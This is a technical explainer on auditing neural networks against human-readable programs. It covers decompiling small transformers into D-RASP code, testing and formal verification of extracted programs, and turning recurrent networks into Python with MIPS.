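# Auditing the Internal Procedures of Neural Networks Against Human-Readable Programs

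## What such an audit claims, and how ordinary code is checked

A neural network is a computer system that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple operations, such as multiplication and addition, using numbers that no person chose. An optimisation process called training sets these numbers by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Developers design this process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

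*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. A successful translation produces a program, which is a series of steps that a person can read and a computer can run, written in a language with fixed rules of execution. An audit tests the claim that such a program describes the network's internal procedure. Because the program is code, part of the audit is ordinary software checking. The harder part is finding out whether the network follows the program's steps or only produces the same answers.

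### One function, many procedures

Two programs can compute the same function by different procedures. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, and a procedure is the series of steps that leads from input to output. For example, one program might find the largest number in the list 3, 9, 4, 7 by going through the list and keeping track of the largest number so far. It starts with 3, replaces it with 9, and keeps the 9 when it reaches 4 and 7. Another program might sort the list into 3, 4, 7, 9 and take the last number. Both return 9 for this list and the correct answer for every other list of numbers.

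Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small networks on this task, using lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks use neither procedure. They weigh all four numbers at once, with exponentially more weight on larger numbers, and copy the most heavily weighted number to the output. On average they are right on 99.92% of lists, so it would be very hard to tell this procedure from a running maximum by looking only at their answers.

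Infinitely many algorithms compute any given function on a finite set of inputs, which is why *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks sameness of output as the weakest kind of equivalence between them. It is also the easiest to check, at least on a finite set, where one can run both programs on every input and compare the outputs. On an infinite set, no general method can decide whether two programs always give the same output. Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes Zenon Pylyshyn's version, in which two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, roughly the set of basic operations.

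Whether two networks produce the same output can depend on when one reads it. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two noisy four-unit networks, one whose units all feed back into each other and one that is a simple chain. Two time steps after the input, both networks follow the same input-output law from each of the 16 possible starting states, but after one step or three, their laws differ. The networks also differ internally. A measure of how far the parts work as an integrated whole is 0.28 bits for the feedback network and zero for the chain.

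### The parts of a network

Training sets a network's weights, which are numbers that stay the same for every input. The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

Most of the networks in later sections are transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single numbers in the maximum task. For each position in the sequence, it keeps a running list of activations called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back.

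The network alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. Each head scores the positions it can draw on, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and brings over a mixture of information in those proportions. Researchers can study which positions a head draws on separately from what it copies from them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then transforms the information at each position without using the others. After the last layer, the network computes a score for every possible output token, and the token with the highest score is the answer. Researchers call a subset of these parts and connections a circuit if they think it is responsible for some behaviour.

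The maximum-finding networks are about as small as transformers get, with one layer, one head and no MLP. Raising a number in the list by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4 on average. At that rate, on the list 3, 9, 4, 7, the 9 gets about 92% of the attention and the 7 gets most of the rest. On the list 9, 8, 8, 8, the 9 gets only about 53% and the 8s share the rest, so one would look for errors on lists like this. Ordinary code that keeps a running maximum doesn't have this weakness, because comparing 9 with 8 is no harder than comparing 9 with 1.

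Recurrent networks instead read a sequence one item at a time and carry a fixed-size set of activations, called the state, from each step to the next. Such a network would be well suited to computing a running maximum.

### Weights as a compiled program

Programmers write readable source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that few people can read. Andrej Karpathy applied this picture to neural networks in his November 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In his analogy, the source code is the dataset and the network's architecture, and training "compiles the dataset into the binary".

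Chris Olah, whose work did most to turn the comparison into a research programme, agrees that a network's weights are like a compiled binary but disagrees about what corresponds to source code. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) said that training goes straight from an objective to a set of weights without producing anything like source code, and that the goal is to produce something like it afterwards. Olah's version is more useful for an auditor, because a dataset of lists and their largest members specifies what a network should output but not whether it will sort, compare or weigh the members to find it.

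The programme began with vision networks. In 2020 *Zoom In* put forward the claim that a network's features (properties of the input that it represents, such as a curve at a certain angle) connect through weights into circuits, and that researchers can study these rigorously. *Curve Circuits* (2021) gave the idea a demanding test: its authors read an algorithm for detecting curves off the weights of a vision network, then built artificial neurons by hand on the same principles, and these responded to curves much as the originals did. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compared weights to compiled assembly instructions and neurons to the registers or variables those instructions act on. At the end of that year Elhage and colleagues took the same ambition to transformers. In June 2022 Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable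 Bases*, set out the parallels in a table, which looks roughly like this once one adds the missing source code from his later talk:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
| --- | --- |
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron, or a direction in the space of activations |
| Source code | None |

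The comparison is weakest in the row about variables. A reader can't understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and Olah considers finding the network's equivalents of x and y arguably the central task. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many respond to several unrelated things, which makes it unclear what the variable is.

### Why the procedure matters when the answers look right

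Image networks sometimes recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, an example that Sharkey and colleagues cite. Such a network can score well on any test drawn from the same kind of photograph, but would presumably do worse on a fish in the sea. Examining its procedure would reveal that it relies on fingers, which the test score does not show.

The problem is general because the number of possible inputs grows quickly with their length. A computer can try all 16,777,216 lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but there are more than a billion billion lists of ten. Olah observes that programmers cope with the same growth because code describes a program's behaviour without listing every input. The code for a running maximum, for example, is as short for ten thousand numbers as for four.

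Some evidence from small transformers supports the connection between readable procedures and behaviour on new inputs. RASP is a family of small languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. One conjecture holds that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, often recovered short programs from networks that kept working on longer inputs, but did not succeed with networks that failed on them. These are correlations on formal tasks, and a failure to find a program might be a failure of the method, but the pattern is what one would expect if a simple procedure is what lets a network handle longer inputs.

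Edsger Dijkstra, a founder of the study of program correctness, took the same view of ordinary software. In a passage that egdaylight quotes, he argues that confidence in a program cannot rest on its external behaviour alone and depends critically on its internal structure.

### How programmers check code

The least formal method is review, in which another person reads the code and looks for mistakes. A reviewer can spot a bad design that no test would expose, but passing review means only that a particular reader found no fault. The stricter methods need a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the maximum task, the specification could be that the output is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger.

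To test a program, programmers run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the specification. They can also generate the inputs automatically. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, describe how engineers at Amazon's cloud computing business use fuzzing, which generates large volumes of random inputs, and property-based testing, which checks a stated property on many generated cases. Passing these tests establishes correctness only on the inputs tried, however many there are, so testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence, as Dijkstra (1970) pointed out in *Notes on Structured Programming*.

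The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains an exception: if the set of possible inputs is finite, testing all of them is a proof. A claim's domain is the set of inputs it covers, so exhaustive checking settles any claim with a finite domain. But a finite domain can be too large to check in practice. The website Scenario Plus reproduces Dijkstra's example of a hardware multiplier with 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications. At tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years.

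Formal verification uses logic to cover every input in a domain when trying each one is impractical. It can use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas. To compare two programs, one encodes both as formulas and uses the solver to search for an input on which their outputs differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the programs are equivalent. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. Sometimes it reaches no decision. *IRONPROOF* (2026) translates programs from the old business language COBOL into Python and uses the solver Z3 to compare the two versions. Of 2,345 programs, 1,563 had no output that the method could express as a formula, because they involved features such as loops or database queries. Z3 proved 606 of the remaining 782 equivalent to their translations and reached no decision on 75.

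A solver checks formulas that encode a program, so its result holds for the program only if the formulas match it. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) use Z3 on programs extracted from transformers. They accept a counterexample only after running the program on it and seeing the wrong answer. When the solver finds no counterexample, they still require a separate argument that the encoding is accurate.

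Loops need a different style of proof, called induction. After one item, the running maximum equals the largest item so far. If that is true after some number of items, comparing the running maximum with the next item and keeping the larger of the two keeps it true. It is therefore true at the end of a list of any length, so a three-line proof covers infinitely many inputs. A proof assistant, such as Lean or HOL Light, is software that checks every step of such a proof. These proofs take effort, and organisations reserve them for code where a mistake would be serious. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* recounts how Amazon's engineers turned to them in 2019 for the system that decides who may access what, although that system already had security reviews and outside penetration tests.

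### Four claims about a network

The weakest claim an audit can make is that the program and the network give the same outputs on a sample of inputs. Huang and colleagues measure this as match accuracy, the share of inputs on which an extracted program gives the same response as the network, and they count an extraction as faithful at 90% or above. A reader needs to know this threshold, which permits disagreement on up to one input in ten, and also what counts as the same response. Huang and colleagues strictly require agreement at every position that was scored in training. An addition task in Lee and colleagues' work shows how much such choices matter, since a network got 75% of individual output tokens right but fewer than 3% of complete answers. Match accuracy compares the program with the network, not with the correct answers, so a good program also reproduces the network's mistakes.

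A stronger claim is that the outputs agree on a whole domain. Lee and colleagues show that a test sample can miss errors. They trained transformers to report how often each value in a list occurs, restricting them so that the trained network converts directly into Python code. One network scored 100% on its test sample but, given seven copies of the number 4, answered six at every position. The code showed that the counting step arrived at seven, but seven was not among the available answers because no training example had required it. The researchers then tested another network of the same design on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, and it failed on 42, or one in about 8,000. After they added examples with larger counts and retrained, all five networks answered every list correctly. These tests compared the network with the specification, but the same exhaustive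 run would show whether a network matches a program on lists of up to seven values, though not on longer ones.

Stating the domain also determines which disagreements matter. In two of *IRONPROOF*'s cases, Z3 found inputs on which the COBOL and Python versions differed. The inputs had no declared range, so the researchers could not tell whether those values belonged to the program's domain and did not count the differences as a refutation.

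Keeping a running maximum and sorting both find the largest number in a list, so comparing outputs cannot show which method a network uses. To distinguish them, an audit has to claim that the network goes through the program's intermediate steps. A running maximum stores the largest number so far in a variable, and overwriting that variable with 60 halfway through a list of smaller numbers changes the answer to 60. If the network follows this procedure, some group of its activations should represent that variable, and changing those activations to represent 60 should have the same effect. Researchers call such a change an intervention. An alignment map specifies which activations represent which variable, and a program together with its alignment map is an explanation of the network.

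The claim means little if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. They found perfect alignments even for untrained language models with random weights. A powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. An auditor therefore has to limit the map's complexity in advance and publish the map, the inputs used for the interventions, and the share of interventions that came out as predicted. Claims about outputs also need a map, though a simple one that specifies which token stands for which input of the program and that the highest-scoring output counts as the answer.

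The last claim is a proved bound for the weights themselves. In the form Gross and colleagues use, it states that a network M with exactly these weights has an expected score of at least b:

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

Here t is an input drawn from a stated distribution, l is its correct label, and f scores the network's answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The distribution serves as the domain, and the gap between b and 1 is the tolerance. Such a bound is more certain than the other claims because it involves no sampling, but it need not involve any procedure. Running a maximum-finding network on all 16.8 million lists proves its exact accuracy without showing how it works. Knowing the procedure makes the proof shorter. Gross and colleagues cut the arithmetic by a factor of about four million by using the fact that the attention head responds to the size of the numbers and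 hardly at all to their order. They could still guarantee an accuracy of 95.3%, averaged over the 151 networks.

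## Translating a trained transformer into a program

Most tasks allow many procedures, so an auditor who writes a program from the task description alone could easily test the wrong one. A safer way is to derive the program from the network's weights. Huang and colleagues do this for small transformers built like GPT-2. They first rewrite the whole network as a program with the same behaviour, which can run to millions of lines. They then remove and simplify as much as they can while keeping the program's answers close to the network's. They call this decompilation, the programmers' term for turning a binary back into source code.

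### A language shaped like a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the original RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which was designed so that its programs correspond to computations a transformer could carry out. A RASP program works on whole sequences at once. It starts with the input tokens and their positions and builds new sequences of the same length from them. Element-wise operations correspond to MLP layers, and the operations select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head. Select compares a value at each position, called the query, with a value at every position, called the key, and marks the pairs that meet a condition. For each query, aggregate then averages the values at the marked positions.

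Suppose the keys are 0, 1, 2, the queries are 1, 2, 3, and the condition is that the key is smaller than the query. Query 1 marks one key, query 2 marks two, and query 3 marks all three. Aggregation averages the values at the marked keys, so the values 10, 20, 30 give 10, 15, 20. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

A RASP program shows one way a transformer could solve a task, but a trained transformer may solve it differently. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, giving each network the number of layers and heads that their handwritten program needed. The best network for each task reached a test accuracy of about 96% or more, but the attention patterns clearly matched the program's in only one task, a version of counting how often each token occurs. Their sorting program needed two layers, yet networks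 with one layer sorted about as well, apparently by counting tokens instead of comparing them. *Tracr* (2023) later introduced a way to compile RASP programs into transformer weights, but translating ordinary trained weights back into a program remained an open problem.

### The four operations of D-RASP

A select that either marks a position or doesn't cannot express uneven attention, such as that of the maximum-finding head, which gives 53% of its attention to a 9 and the rest to three 8s. Huang and colleagues therefore defined a dialect called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), whose operations use the same arithmetic as a transformer. Each of its ordinary variables holds a list of numbers for every position. Two of these variables, token and pos, exist from the start. The list in token has one slot for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the slot for the token at that position and 0 everywhere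 else (a one-hot list). The variable pos does the same for positions.

**Select** gives a score to every pair of positions:

α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

Here i is the position that receives information, s is the position it might come from, q and k are two variables, and A is a table of numbers. If q and k are both the variable token, the formula looks up the entry of A in the row for the token at i and the column for the token at s. A shorter form, α(i, s) = b k(s), scores only the source position.

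**Aggregate** adds up the scores from one or more selects, turns the total α into shares, and mixes the values x in those proportions:

v(i) = Σ<sub>s≤i</sub> share(i, s) · x(s), where share(i, s) = e<sup>α(i, s)</sup> / Σ<sub>r≤i</sub> e<sup>α(i, r)</sup>

The sums stop at i because these transformers never use later tokens. Without a select, the shares are equal, so the result is a plain average.

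**Element-wise operations** apply a function f to the variables at a single position: v(i) = f(v₁(i), …, vₙ(i)). The function can be anything, including an MLP taken from the network.

**Project** turns a variable into a score for every possible output token: p(i) = A v(i). For each token, the program adds the scores from all its project lines. If the task has one correct next token, the program outputs the token with the highest total. If several next tokens are allowed, it accepts every token with a positive total.

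### An exact translation with millions of lines

The translation relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the input, the stream is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the weights that turn tokens and positions into activations. A head computes its attention scores by multiplying the streams at two positions by its query weights Q and key weights K. Since each stream is a sum of two terms, the score is a sum of four products:

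(E·token + P·pos)ᵀ QᵀK (E·token + P·pos) =
tokenᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token + tokenᵀ (EᵀQᵀKP) pos + posᵀ (PᵀQᵀKE) token + posᵀ (PᵀQᵀKP) pos

Each product is one select, with the matrix in brackets as its A. These matrices make the program readable. At each position, a residual stream might hold 256 numbers that mean little individually, but EᵀQᵀKE has a row and a column for each token, so a person can look up how strongly the token 9 attends to the token 10.

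Two aggregates then record the mixtures of tokens and of positions that the head brings over. The MLP becomes an element-wise operation on everything computed so far, and each variable gets a project line. For a transformer with one layer and one head, the program has 13 lines: four selects, two aggregates, one element-wise operation, five projects and a final line that adds the scores.

Deeper networks translate into much longer programs, because the program keeps a separate variable for every path by which information can travel. For example, token information that went through the second head of layer 1 and the fourth head of layer 2 has its own variable. Each head copies every earlier variable and needs a select for every pair of them. With four heads per layer and a separate MLP operation for each variable, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 at the input to 20,000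 after four layers. Huang and colleagues trained two networks to find the most frequent character in a string. The single-layer network translates into 56 lines and the four-layer network into 16,201,616, of which 16 million are selects in the last layer.

Layer normalization complicates this. Before each attention or MLP layer, a GPT-2-style transformer subtracts the mean of the activations at a position and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor changes with the input, so the stream no longer splits into terms that one can treat separately. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant γ′:

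(x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε) · γ + β ⇒ (x − mean(x)) γ′ + β

They prove that if this replacement leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, a D-RASP program computes exactly the same outputs. In practice, they train γ′ to keep the outputs as close as possible to the originals. Any remaining difference lowers the match accuracy between the program and the original network.

### Shortening the program

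To shorten a program, Huang and colleagues close off connections inside the network and observe how its outputs change. Each connection has a gate with a trainable probability of staying open. When a gate is closed, the receiving part gets the same list of numbers for every input, so the connection no longer carries any information. Training chooses these numbers to do as little damage as possible, and adjusts all the gates at once to minimise

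KL(original output ‖ pruned output) + λ · (expected number of open connections)

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger λ gives a shorter and usually less faithful program. The researchers try many values and keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%.

They prune in stages to avoid writing out all 16 million lines. They first prune connections between whole components, such as from one head to another, which removes every path that runs along those connections. They then split what is left into individual paths and prune again, and finally do the same for the pairs of variables inside each attention score. They also try to replace each multi-input MLP with a sum of newly trained single-input MLPs, since a function of one variable is easier to understand.

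The surviving program still contains matrices and MLPs full of learned numbers. The researchers wrote a library of simple replacements for these, called primitives. One matrix primitive makes a position attend to the position just before it, and another makes a token attend to copies of itself. One MLP primitive passes its input through unchanged, and another, called hardening, puts a 1 in the slot with the largest value and 0 in the rest. The method accepts a primitive only if the program still matches the network closely enough. If no primitive fits a matrix, further training pushes the matrix's entries towards zero and whole numbers.

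Most operations in the published programs did not fit the library. Its primitives replaced 34% of the selects, 30% of the projects and 19% of the MLP operations.

### Finding the most frequent character

Both networks trained on this task, the one with 56 lines and the one with more than 16 million, come down to the same three lines. With the notation slightly simplified, they are:

```
1. a1     = aggregate(no select, values = token)
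2. scores = project(a1, each letter to itself, markers to zero)
3. output = softmax(scores)
```

For the string "obro", the network receives a start marker, the four letters and a separator, and must answer at the separator. Line 1 averages the one-hot lists of all six tokens, so a1 holds 2/6 for o and 1/6 each for b, r and the two markers. Line 2 multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000 and gives the markers 0, so o scores about 3,333 and b and r score about 1,667 each. Line 3 turns these scores into probabilities, and o gets practically all of the probability.

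The program gives the same answer as the one-layer network on 99% of test inputs and as the four-layer network on nearly 100%. It gives tied letters equal scores, so it doesn't explain how a network would choose between them.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten copies of the one-layer network from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different sets of connections across the ten copies, but all ten translated into the same program. A program does not record which of the four heads does the averaging, so it can show that networks share a procedure even when their circuits look different.

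### Copying a string without repeats

In this task, the network reads a string of distinct numbers and has to reproduce it after a separator, followed by an end marker. One network with two layers and one head per layer would translate into 132 lines by the researchers' formula. Pruning and the library reduce it to seven:

```
1. s1      = select(query = pos, key = pos, where key = query - 1)
2. a1      = aggregate(s1, values = token)
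3. s2      = select(query = token, key = a1, where key = query;
                    if query is a marker, where key = start marker)
4. a2      = aggregate(s2, values = token)
5. scores1 = project(a2, each number to itself, markers to zero)
6. scores2 = project(constant that favours the end marker)
7. output  = softmax(scores1 + scores2)
```

Lines 1 and 2 store the previous token at each position. Lines 3 and 4 take the current token, find the place where that token was the previous one, and fetch the token there. For the string 1 3 4 2, the variables are as follows:

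| Token | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | start | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| a2 | | | | | | start and 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator |
| Output | | | | | | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | end |

For example, when the network has just written 3, the only earlier position with a 3 in a1 holds the 4, so it writes 4 next. The start marker can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it, so the separator fetches an equal mixture of the start marker and the 1. Line 5 ignores markers, which leaves the 1. After the last number, the program fetches only the separator. Line 5 then gives no number a score, and the constant in line 6 gives the end marker the highest score.

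The code also shows why the numbers have to be distinct. In the string 1 3 1 4, both the 3 and the 4 follow a 1, so the program would fetch a mixture of the two. Researchers had already found heads in language models that work like lines 3 and 4, which they call induction heads, and theorists had proposed this procedure for copying. The method recovered the whole procedure automatically, and every operation matched one in the library. The program matches the network on 94% of inputs.

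### Which networks gave readable programs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For a formal language, the network has to predict at every position which symbols may come next. They varied the number of layers and heads, the width and the training settings, and for each task kept at least the network that did best on longer inputs. They counted a network as generalizing if its output was entirely correct for at least 90% of inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

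| | Generalized to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which no network generalized were copying strings with repeats, binary addition, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The split was just as clear among the additional networks for algorithmic tasks, some of which had failed to learn tasks that other networks learned well.

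Three of the nine successes with formal languages provide little evidence about whether the method can untangle attention, because their programs don't move any information between positions. The program for the language of strings made only of 1s is a single constant, and each of the other two is a table of which symbol may follow which.

The agreement between generalizing and decompiling is also weaker for individual networks. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. In copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten generalized but only seven could be decompiled. In a task with three interleaved majority votes, two networks could be decompiled although none of the ten generalized.

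### What a 90% match leaves open

The threshold is a judgement call that Huang and colleagues say they based on common sense. It applies to an average over random inputs, so meeting it doesn't show whether the disagreements are scattered or concentrated in one kind of input that an auditor would care about. An error on one list in 8,000, like the one Lee and colleagues found by exhaustive testing, would hardly change the average.

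The 90% also applies to the program after pruning, and later simplifications can lower match accuracy. One program for the interleaved majority votes fell from 92% to 80%, and one for counting up from one number to another fell from 94% to 86%. These drops are exceptions, since the average over all decompiled networks is 95% both before and after the library replacements. For both tasks, a network with a different architecture gave a program that stayed above 90%. Still, an auditor should ask for the match accuracy of the final program, since that is the one people will read.

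More than one program can pass the 90% threshold, but the results are fairly stable. For 10 of 21 networks, every pruning run that reached the threshold produced the published program. For 17 of the 21, the set of surviving connections was always a subset or superset of the published one. For the other four, some runs kept a set that was neither.

Matching outputs are also only partial evidence that the program follows the network's procedure. The program comes from the network's weights, so it is much more likely to reflect that procedure than a program written to fit the answers. But the single-input MLPs, the primitives and the constants that replace closed connections are all additions, and any of them could introduce a step that the network doesn't take.

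### Operations that the library does not cover

An extracted program can contain an MLP that nobody has translated. A computer can run the line of the program that calls it, but a person has to work out what the MLP does from examples of its inputs and outputs.

This works well for one network that learned to match brackets nested up to four deep. Its program averages all the tokens so far, as in the most-frequent-character program, and passes the result through an MLP to get the scores. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is the weight of a single token. After four opening brackets, the shares are 0.8 for opening brackets, 0 for closing brackets and 0.2 for the start marker. The MLP scores another opening bracket at −9.56, a closing bracket at 6.22 and the end of the string at −9.10, so only a closing bracket may follow. From examples like this, Huang and colleagues infer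 that another opening bracket is allowed if fewer than four are unmatched, a closing bracket if at least one is unmatched, and the end if none are. This rule is short and matches the definition of the task. The program also suggests that the network might fail on long strings, because in a string of 100 tokens one unmatched bracket changes the balance of the shares by only about 1%.

The sorting program is harder to judge:

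```
1. s1     = select(query = token, key = token, learned matrix)
2. a1     = aggregate(s1, values = token)
3. m1     = element-wise operation(a1), a learned MLP
4. scores = project(m1, each token to itself)
5. output = softmax(scores)
```

The learned matrix in line 1 has its largest entries where the key is slightly larger than the query. When the network sorts 10, 15, 4, 9 and has just written 4, most of the attention therefore goes to 9, the next larger number. After 15 there is no larger number, so the attention spreads out, which causes the MLP to favour the end marker. Huang and colleagues call line 3 hardening because it picks the number with the largest share.

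Hardening is in the library, however, and the method tries every suitable primitive before leaving an MLP in place. Since line 3 is still an MLP, replacing it with plain hardening must have lowered the match accuracy below 90%. Part of the reason may be the end marker, which hardening alone would not produce. So "repeatedly pick the next larger number" is a good summary of the program, but it has not passed the test that the program passed. The same is true of any verbal description of a line that the library does not cover. An auditor could test such a description by writing it as code, substituting the code for the MLP and measuring the match accuracy again.

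The learned parts of a program can also change while a network's performance stays the same. Huang and colleagues decompiled one network at two points while training it to copy strings without repeated pairs. At step 3,300, the network matched pairs of tokens using only selects and aggregates. Later, it used an MLP to combine three neighbouring tokens into one variable and matched on that. Its accuracy on the longest inputs was above 99% at both points. An extracted program therefore describes one set of weights, and further training could make it out of date without noticeably changing the test scores.

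### Short programs and longer inputs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced the conjecture that links short RASP programs to success on longer inputs, and it contains RASP programs for tasks such as counting and copying distinct tokens. The intuition is that if a short program solves a task at every length, it fits the short training examples and is simple enough for training to find, and a model that learns it will also handle longer inputs.

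Theorists have since proved a version of this for C-RASP, a dialect that works by counting how often conditions hold. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantee assumes an idealized form of learning, in which a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs settles on a single algorithm. It doesn't cover one network trained once on inputs of up to 50 tokens. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no method can compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general. For a restricted class of programs, a sufficient length can be computed, but the bound is exponential.

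These theories could not establish whether trained networks contain the programs in question. The decompiled programs are direct evidence that some do. Huang and colleagues also connect these programs to the theory formally, by proving that D-RASP programs that do not use positions, have suitably restricted numbers and round their results compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs. The evidence from the decompiled programs covers only inputs up to three times the training length, the longest tested.

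### When decompilation fails

When a network that doesn't generalize can't be decompiled, Huang and colleagues treat the failure as a finding about the network. They argue that such a network probably relies on a collection of heuristics, so there is no short program to find. In their conference slides, they restrict the method to networks that generalize and implement RASP algorithms.

To test this explanation, the researchers checked whether the method had failed on six networks only because it was trying to reproduce their erratic answers on long inputs. These networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on much longer ones. When the researchers asked for a match on short inputs alone, three of the six could be decompiled. For the other three, making layer normalization linear still destroyed almost all agreement, even on inputs that the networks handled perfectly.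 The researchers also pruned networks with the original layer normalization in place, and most of those that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. This supports the view that many of them really are more tangled, at least when described in terms of heads, MLPs and the connections between them.

For five formal languages, networks generalized but could not be decompiled, probably for different reasons. One language is the set of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Theory predicts that C-RASP cannot express this language, so the absence of a short program is not surprising. Another is bracket matching to depth three. The method succeeded at depths two, four and twelve, and the depth-three network got every test input right with one layer and one head. Decompilation failed because the network's layer normalization could not be made linear.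 Depth three alone is unlikely to lack a short procedure, so this failure more likely reflects the method's linearity assumption or a quirk of that network.

A failure on one network is therefore weak evidence that the network has no readable procedure. To look for the cause, an auditor can retrain the network from several random starting points, restrict the domain, or restore the original layer normalization. Even if the failure persists, the network may have a short program in a language whose basic operations differ from D-RASP's.

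## Other ways to obtain a readable program

The decompilation method of Huang and colleagues applies to small transformers built like GPT-2, and it fails on some of those. An auditor with a different kind of network, or a much larger one, needs another way to get a program. Some alternatives also translate an existing network. Others produce a new network that is readable from the start, which helps only if the developer is willing to replace the old one.

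### Turning recurrent networks into Python

A finite-state machine has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. A recurrent network that reads only whole numbers often works like one, because its state takes only certain values. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, relied on this when they built MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which automatically turns recurrent networks into Python. The networks have the form

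h(i) = f(h(i − 1), x(i))
y(i) = g(h(i))

where x(i) is the input at step i, h(i) is the state, y(i) is the output, and f and g are small MLPs. The finished program is a loop with the same two lines, so the task is to replace f and g with formulas.

MIPS starts by training the smallest network it can find that reaches 100% test accuracy. Its weights still look random, because training does not favor simple weights over others that give the same outputs. When f is linear, for example, one can multiply the state by any invertible matrix and undo the multiplication elsewhere in the network without changing the outputs. MIPS therefore looks for a version of the network in which the numbers in the state affect one another as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

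The next step, the integer autoencoder, collects the states the network passes through and checks whether they lie on a regular grid. Suppose the state is a single number and takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 0.2 + 1.5k, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS replaces the state with k and writes a table of how k changes with each input. If the states form clusters instead, and the number of clusters is a power of two, MIPS treats them as combinations of bits. It tries every way of assigning bits to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

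Finally, symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. If reading a 1 always raises k by one and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged, the formula is k + x, and the network is counting 1s. MIPS tries linear formulas first, then searches all formulas of up to six symbols.

The researchers tested MIPS on 62 tasks with short lists of whole numbers and got a program with 100% accuracy for 32 of them. One was a ripple-carry adder, which adds two binary numbers digit by digit, carrying as people do on paper. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

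MIPS came close on many of the tasks it failed. In some, the states almost formed a grid, but a few entries in the table were wrong, so no short formula fitted. Other networks stored a continuous quantity, which violates the assumption that the network is a finite-state machine. The 62 tasks include only those on which training produced a perfect network. Michaud and colleagues scored the programs against the correct answers, so their results don't show how well MIPS would reproduce an imperfect network's mistakes, which an auditor would especially want to see.

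### Transformers built from discrete parts

An ordinary transformer adds the results of all its parts to one residual stream, where they overlap, so symbolic regression has no separate variables to relate. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the overlap by changing the architecture. Its Discrete Transformer, which builds on an earlier design called Transformer Programs, keeps a list of single numbers at each position, and each part of the network appends its result to the list. An attention head copies one number from one position. An MLP takes a small fixed number of entries from the list, usually two, and returns one number. The output is a weighted sum of the entries.

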